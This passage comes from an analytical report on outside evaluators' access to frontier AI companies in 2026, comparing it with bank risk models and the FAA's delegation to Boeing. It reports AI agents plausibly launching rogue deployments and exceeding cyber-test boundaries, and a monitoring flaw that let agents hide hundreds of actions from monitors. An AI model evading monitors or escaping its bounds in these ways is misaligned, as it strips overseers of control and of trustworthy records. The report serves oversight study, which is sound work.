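This is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, partly inferred, and they admit that the code leaves room for others. The code requires signatories to give outsiders who monitor a model after its release the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers before release should get the same, since the security risk is similar. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The code asks for training data, test sets and past results too, but only as appropriate for the risk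 and the method of testing. Companies and evaluators can therefore disagree about what the code requires even when both quote it accurately.

Charnock and colleagues thought Level 2 was "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". At the time, they could find no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access, or more information about its training data than Level 1 requires. By November, at least one developer had done each.

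### What the companies agreed to in 2026

The Frontier Risk Report came from the broadest arrangement. From 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished details METR could disclose. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't have made these deployments very robust against security measures, but expected robust deployments to become more likely within months.

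The companies had no right to approve the public report. But until a company approved the release of its own information, it could leave without METR disclosing its departure. The published report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. Dye described the same problem in company forecasts.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers read internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't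 verified this.

Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its three tiers:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
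- Evaluators at the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- The third tier adds access much like an employee's. METR has this, with six of its staff using Anthropic's offices, laptops and internal systems.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November. Its assessors receive some of the resources that its own researchers use, according to the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Each has a different job:

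- Apollo Research will assess whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and choose its own priorities within that run. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitors again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
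- Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, will analyse them during training.

Apollo Research published the most detail about its terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating training, evaluations and the company's internal use of models.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What outsiders can see | Contact with staff | Length | Publication |
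|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, information on internal use and monitoring | Staff who worked on the exercise | One month | Companies can't veto the report, but can redact their own information or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Three weeks | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators can't disclose |
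| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and records | Frequent meetings and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic can remove anything non-public, and METR can disclose that it did |
| METR at Anthropic's third tier | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | Employees encouraged to share information | Since October | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |
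| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data | Employees OpenAI has approved | Four months | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |

These arrangements don't fit on a single level of the January scale. Apollo will see relevant training data and the rewards that models received in reinforcement learning, which is close to Level 3 for information. Its time is also well over Level 3's minimum. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's use of the models as sending queries to checkpoints, which is Level 1. Developers have been quicker to open their records than their models' internals. Goodfire is the exception, since its work at OpenAI depends on analysing internals, which no outsider had piloted on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote.

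Companies have shared training records, checkpoints and time with outsiders, so the claim that developers can't share these advantages is wrong. There is much less experience with sharing access to fine-tuning and model internals.

### Stolen weights and escaped models

The most serious security worry is that an evaluator, or a spy who has hacked one, will steal the model. The simplest reply, from Casper and colleagues, is that evaluators can work through the developer's systems without a copy of the weights. But Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with enough access to activations and gradients may still be able to reconstruct parts of a model, in extreme cases even its weights. Access this deep therefore calls for further precautions, such as accounts that expire, logs of everything an evaluator does, and work on the developer's premises.

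In the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the laptops the researchers used never left the building. The researchers still found holes in the monitoring system, so a review can be useful even under tight physical security.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make such precautions systematic. They ran a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff from frontier companies. The taskforce divided the danger into seven categories:

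- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- tampering with the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways round its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- stolen passwords and other credentials;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

The taskforce then rated the severity of each for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. For each category it lists technical, procedural and contractual precautions, and assigns each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles come from ordinary computer security. Evaluators should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an attacker had already got in.

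A developer that uses this matrix has to explain which threat makes a given kind of access too dangerous. That is harder than citing security in general. The severity ratings are only indicative, though, and the work covers private evaluators, not regulators. Google supported the project financially. Developers have reason to prefer tight restrictions, so it is somewhat reassuring that the project treats secure access as a practical problem with known kinds of solution.

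A newer worry is that the model will escape during testing. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Some of these tests use models with weakened safeguards, so a careless evaluator could do serious damage. That risk is a good reason to check an evaluator's sandbox before sending it such a model, but not much of a reason to prefer self-assessment, because the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation that OpenAI was running itself.

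### Trade secrets and the right to publish

An evaluator that keeps its findings confidential can still help the company, but the public benefits only from what the evaluator can publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible.

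Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, but that those it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But in June its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a note at the top of the post.

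Companies can use approval rights for more than protecting secrets. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article that relays Reuters' reporting, OpenAI removed non-public data from the report on the Hugging Face attack but also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said that their main conclusions survived.

Companies also worry that evaluators will remember secrets and take them to a competitor. Reuters lists two proposed remedies, both of which would make evaluators less useful. One is to have company employees observe embedded teams at work, which might make other employees less candid. The other is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule covered whole organisations, METR couldn't hold its current agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose some of the comparisons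 between companies that only outsiders can make. A rule covering only individuals would do less harm, although small organisations would struggle to staff two separate teams.

Anthropic's October terms are a better compromise. The company can't veto METR's findings, and it can redact only narrowly defined kinds of information. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publicly describe and dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Outsiders then know that something is missing, so a company that redacts evidence of danger has to expect suspicion.

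These terms may be a large improvement on the terms of METR's study of research speed, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, for instance, aren't obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture. Nobody will know whether the new terms are better until METR publishes a report under them that contains something Anthropic would rather keep private.

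### Staying on good terms

Until laws or contracts guarantee access, an evaluator who annoys a company may not be invited back. METR was unusually frank about this in the Frontier Risk Report, saying that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected both the design of the exercise and individual decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

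This last admission is less damaging than it sounds, since a careful reviewer would drop a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. The high bar for disclosing redactions is more worrying. METR disclosed them only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Under pressure to keep four companies happy, it will probably decide borderline cases in their favour. In the earlier model, an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill acquires some of its bias, and better access can make this worse by giving the evaluator more to lose.

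The usual remedy is to agree on the rules before anyone knows the findings. METR proposed on 14 October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo obtained a version of this at OpenAI, under which it can say publicly what it couldn't assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI also agreed not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such clauses make it harder to punish an evaluator during a project, but they don't oblige the company to sign another agreement afterwards.

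More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access, and protection for auditors from company retaliation, according to РБК-Україна. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to independent assessment but gives no clear instructions for it, so the companies still choose their evaluators and largely decide the terms.

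### Six people for a whole company

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, responded to Anthropic's announcement by saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the important omissions will be in whatever it doesn't reach. Krell supports the arrangement but wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable.

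Krell is right about a full audit. A team of six is also more than a tenth of METR's staff of fewer than 50. Putting a team that size into each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, about half the organisation, not counting anyone working on new tests or measuring public models.

Evaluators can respond by attempting less. Apollo will also use six people, but for one kind of danger, subversion by the model. It has divided this into four claims that evidence could contradict:

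1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it inside the company.
4. If they did, OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Such a list also lets readers see what nobody checked. A narrow review can be thorough, but the public may mistake it for a finding that the model is safe overall, and a company has little reason to correct them.

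Outside reviews also take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and prepare documents. Charnock and colleagues list this as one of the two main obstacles to wider access, alongside security. They suggest that each developer appoint a liaison and that everybody use standard terms, so that staff don't have to negotiate each test separately. Embedding evaluators should also reduce the conflict with release dates, because an evaluator who is already following a training run doesn't need to start from scratch when the finished model arrives three weeks before launch.

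### Who pays

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept free use of companies' models, but this seems a fairly minor conflict of interest, since METR couldn't do the tests without them.

Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic pays to work inside Anthropic, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Accenture is a large consulting company and presumably hopes to sell more AI work. Reuters reports that Faculty's job includes testing models' capabilities, attacking the models and checking whether they behave as intended. A commercial company can hire faster than a nonprofit that depends on donors, but it might lose a customer by writing a critical report.

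Goodfire's role at OpenAI is even less like an auditor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may help safety, perhaps more than a public report would, but research that a developer commissions mainly for its own use is closer to self-assessment with outside help than to an independent check.

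### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

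Apollo's terms are stricter than an ordinary employee's in other ways too. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can propose names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

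The rule about confirmation has some merit, because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a published report needs better evidence than a casual conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The requirement to report unapproved conversations is harder to defend, because an employee whose concern management has ignored shouldn't have to go through management first.

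Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

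OpenAI's answer is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't show that the company kept Altman's promise. In November OpenAI described the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention the September pledge. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, which requires less. Anthropic had given METR something much closer to employee access a month earlier, so the absence of standards can't fully explain OpenAI's stricter terms.

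Apollo accepted the limits on its access anyway, seven weeks after Apollo Research had argued that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee. It calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo finds no subversion under these terms, that will therefore be weak evidence that there isn't any, though Apollo at least has the right to say why.

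### Three dismissals

Outsiders learn from employees only if employees think it's safe to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation.

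OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the company's investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but didn't say what it was.

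The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says it also implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

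Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without disclosing more sensitive information or risking a lawsuit, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. But both sides agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of the dispute, and that can make other employees more careful even if they don't know who is right. Wang described the message to her former colleagues as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

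The episode also points to an unexpected advantage of OpenAI's list of approved staff, which is that employees on it know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. Korbak apparently thought he knew he was allowed to talk to METR. Anthropic encourages all employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This gives permission to more people but may leave more doubt about its limits.

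The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far, and METR was one of the four organisations in November's announcement.

### What outsiders still can't see

As of December 2026, METR has the widest access of any evaluator described here, but Anthropic still withholds three kinds of material from it, including legally privileged information and customer data. The privileged information is unlikely to matter much for testing a model. Customer data is more important because it would show how people misuse the models in practice. An evaluator who wanted to know what users did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, for example, would have to rely largely on the company's own summary. Privacy is a good reason to withhold customer data, though the company could let evaluators design searches of the data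 without reading the conversations.

The ban on seeing the model's architecture could become the most serious of the three. Whether a model does a lot of hidden computation depends partly on its design and affects how far anyone can trust its chain of thought. METR's 2025 checklist includes this question. An evaluator who can't see the design has to accept a written assurance or test for hidden reasoning indirectly.

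OpenAI's outside assessors can't read internal messages, contact staff freely, or examine anything beyond the models, claims and periods in their agreements. These limits matter because, as Apollo Research argues, many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, one OpenAI team saw warning signs that didn't reach the people who handled the July incident. An assessor who could read both teams' messages and talk to anybody might have made the connection, whereas one limited to an approved list of staff and a fixed set of questions would have had to know in advance whom to ask.

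## Banks and aircraft makers: what happened when regulators relied on firms' better knowledge

Supervisors gave banks much of the work of assessing their own risk, on the grounds that the banks knew more, and this let researchers measure how far banks' assessments were biased in their own favour. Nobody has measured this bias in AI developers' assessments of their own models. The US aviation regulator also gave aircraft makers much of the work of assessing their own aircraft, and after two crashes several official inquiries examined how well this had worked.

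### Letting banks grade their own loans

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agrees on the minimum that banks must hold. Under its 1988 rules, a bank that lent a company €100 without security had to hold €8 of capital, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer lending to them.

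Banks already graded every borrower, which supervisors couldn't do. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank use its own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted the estimate into the amount of capital the bank had to hold. For a €100 loan, a bank had to hold about €5.19 if it estimated the chance at 0.38%, and about €6.09 at 0.54%. Supervisors had to approve every model behind these estimates first, and banks had to check the models against actual defaults each year.

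In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German banks that used their own risk models to set their capital requirements. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data chose to do this, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans. They switched one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, therefore, the same banks were estimating default risk both for loans where the estimate determined how much capital they needed and for loans where it did not yet do so.

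| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate didn't yet matter |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that affected capital were about a third too low. The recession can't easily explain this, because the same banks' other estimates were slightly too high over the same years. Differences between borrowers can't easily explain it either, because Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year, and those that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

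The banks' estimates fell furthest below actual default rates on the loans they rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital under the formula. In the quarter of loans rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans.

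The banks did know their borrowers, though. The models that determined capital predicted which borrowers would default better than the models still awaiting approval did, although at least part of the difference arose because supervisors approved the better models first. But a bank can rank its borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of all of them. Capital requirements depend on the level of risk as well as the ranking, and capability thresholds for AI models likewise depend on the level of capability.

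### How the supervisors missed it

Behn and colleagues found no sudden drop in a bank's estimate of an existing borrower's default risk when the loan moved to the new system. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a drop. Banks underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. They underestimated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more on loans granted in the year after the reform than on loans granted in the year before it.

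This could have happened without cheating. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the cheapest loan and win the business, so the bank accumulates loans whose risk it has underestimated. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud.

Many of the banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters. Supervisors assessed the models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they couldn't see the interest rates on the loans. The pattern was clear only to researchers who had data on loans from all the banks and several years of defaults. Behn and colleagues can't rule out that some supervisors were too close to the banks, but their findings can be explained without that.

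A supervisor can also compare what different banks report about the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, did this with large US loans that several banks had made jointly. They compared each default estimate that fifteen banks reported between 2010 and 2013 with the median for that loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

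Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. The gap between them and well-capitalized banks could reach a percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement for a typical loan by about a third. It was wider for private companies, which outsiders know less about and where banks have more discretion. The study didn't compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it doesn't show which banks were right. But the low-capital banks' estimates were also less useful for explaining the interest rates those banks charged, so these banks had apparently left relevant information out of their reports.

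### Daily feedback didn't cure the bias

Trading desks get feedback much faster than lenders do. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 days a quarter, and anyone with the daily results can count how often it loses more than that. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches for 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

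The banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The average for the whole period was 0.54, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would have thought the reports were accurate. Some of the rise during the crisis was bad luck, since markets fell further than anyone's model predicted. To separate this from under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable reports.

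Regulators punished banks for too many breaches by raising their capital requirements. The requirement was normally three times the reported figure (scaled up to ten days), but the multiplier rose to as much as four for banks with ten or more breaches in a year. A bank that reported half its true figure and received the maximum penalty would hold twice its true figure, a third less than the three times held by an honest bank, unless the regulator also made it fix the model. The penalty also came months later, when a struggling bank might have recovered.

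A bank can report a low trading-risk figure without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data a bank used, and that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. An AI developer has similar freedom in choosing the test harness, the prompts and the number of attempts.

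### Inspections and floors

Supervisors later checked the models much more thoroughly. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 problems that the banks had to correct, and a €275 billion increase in risk-weighted assets, the total that determines a bank's capital requirement. MFSA's *ECB’s large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks’ internal models*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator, puts the increase at 12% for the models investigated. At a minimum requirement of 8%, the €275 billion increase meant the banks needed about €22 billion more capital.

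The ECB was checking whether the models followed the rules, so the increase includes honest mistakes as well as bias. Even so, inspectors with access to the models and the power to order changes found many problems that the banks' own annual reviews had missed. They found them only more than a decade after the models came into use.

The Basel Committee also stopped relying so heavily on banks' estimates. Its 2017 reforms restrict how banks may estimate risk and set a minimum for the estimated probability of default, which is 0.05% for companies. That minimum wouldn't have helped much in Germany, where the average estimate for the safest quarter of loans was already 0.06%. The reforms' output floor, which limits the total saving from using models, is more useful. It prevents a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

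With the old standard charge of €8 per €100, the floor would be €5.80. For the German loans that banks rated safest, the banks' models produced a charge of €1.90, while actual defaults implied €6.10. The floor applies to a bank's whole business, so a bank could still hold too little against some loans if it held more against others. But the floor would have prevented much of the shortfall, and supervisors would not have had to find the fault in any particular model. It works like the fixed minimum of precaution in the earlier economic model.

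### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new airliner's design is safe. Since the 1950s, Congress has let it delegate parts of this work to qualified people outside the government, known as designees. Many designees work for the manufacturer whose designs they check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that designees did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

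Aircraft makers' engineers know the design, and there are many more of them than the FAA has. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. Boeing had managed these employees itself since 2009. Before that, they had reported more directly to the FAA.

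Elwell could cite an excellent safety record, with one passenger killed in an accident on a US airline in the previous ten years, in more than 90 million flights. This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weaker evidence that delegation made it safe, since pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and decades of accident investigations all contributed. The US figure also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that had brought Elwell to the Senate, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

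### What didn't reach the FAA

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose of the MAX down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need said they didn't. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. So some of the information was already inside the FAA but hadn't reached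 the staff who needed it, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anybody had told the agency.

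Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the designees who responded reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

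Under delegation, the FAA was supposed to review the new and risky parts of the design itself and leave the routine parts to Boeing. But it relied on Boeing's description to decide which parts were routine. This matters most for AI testing because, under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, the developer likewise decides when to call in outside assessors. A developer that is wrong about its model will probably also be wrong about whether it needs them.

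The FAA made serious mistakes of its own, even when it had relevant information. After the crash in Indonesia, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months later. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

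The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must review the assumptions behind critical design features before delegating work on them. The law also gives the FAA a say over which company employees may act on its behalf, forbids managers from interfering with them, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

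Congress kept delegation, though. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its designees had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them. After the crashes, the FAA took over the final safety sign-off for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these sign-offs again.

### How AI testing differs

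Banks and their supervisors agree on what they are estimating, because a default is a recorded event and two banks that lend to the same company are trying to predict the same thing. Aircraft regulations also specify how unlikely a catastrophic failure must be. Nobody has an equivalent measure for whether an AI model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, or whether it is doubling the speed of research. This weakens the case for self-assessment, because bank estimates were most doubtful where banks had the most discretion, and AI developers have much more. But the lack of settled methods, which Cotra pointed out, also makes outsiders less reliable.

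The Basel Committee could also fall back on an agreed standard method for calculating risk. The method is crude, but a supervisor can use it without trusting the bank, and the output floor is based on it. AI has no such method, so a regulator would have to set a floor with a simpler rule, such as requiring certain safeguards for any model trained with more than a given amount of computing power. Some harmless models would then be subject to unnecessary safeguards, just as the 1988 rules made banks hold more capital than necessary against loans to safe borrowers.

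Regulators are much weaker in AI. Bank supervisors must approve each model before a bank can use it to set capital, and can order changes afterwards. The FAA can ground an aircraft. Outside evaluators need an AI company's invitation, and their main sanction is to publish what they find. This is a strong reason not to rely on self-assessment, since the German banks and Boeing slanted or withheld information even under regulators with far more power. It also suggests that voluntary access for a handful of evaluators won't be enough. The ECB's inspectors found thousands of problems because they could look at many models, compare banks and insist on corrections.

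Regulators will also find it harder to compare AI developers than banks. Plosser and Santos could measure bias because several banks had assessed the same loan, but each AI developer normally assesses only its own models. The closest equivalent was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. If developers did this regularly, and rated the danger of a rival's model on the scale they use for their own, a regulator could at least see which developers rate which models leniently.

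Liability, even for large losses, doesn't guarantee that a firm will be candid with its regulator. By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the MAX crisis at more than $18 billion, and a year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. The possibility of such losses hadn't made it tell the FAA what it knew. Banks have a weaker incentive to be careful, because deposit insurance and the hope of a rescue shift part of their losses to others. In an AI catastrophe, a developer would be closer to the banks' position, since the harm could far exceed what it could pay. Courts have also had much less practice in deciding who is responsible for what an AI model does. This makes a developer's word less reliable than a manufacturer's.

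The biggest difference between these industries and AI is feedback. Trading desks learn every day whether their estimates were too low, lenders learn within a year or so, and airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Researchers could therefore measure the banks' bias, and investigators could find the fault in the MAX. AI developers get plenty of feedback on ordinary failures, such as jailbreaks and agents that exceed their instructions, but so far none on the catastrophes that their risk reports are mainly about. If an AI company rated a catastrophic risk at 0.06% when it was really 0.53%, the same error the German banks made on their safest loans, years could pass without any sign of the mistake, and the regulator couldn't measure the bias or correct for it.

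Outsiders lack that feedback too, so nobody can show that their estimates of catastrophic risk are better. Still, both cases suggest where outsiders should look hardest. German banks understated their estimates most where a small change saved the most capital. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a result just below a capability threshold, where a slightly higher figure would mean new safeguards or a delayed release. Outsiders should check figures like Anthropic's private estimate of just under two, when its threshold was two, whether or not anyone understated them.

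AI developers may be less biased than the banks were when assessing models that are clearly safe. A bank could make money from each reduction in a loan's risk estimate, and nobody outside would see it. AI developers publish much of their reasoning, and lowering a risk estimate benefits them only if it is near a threshold.
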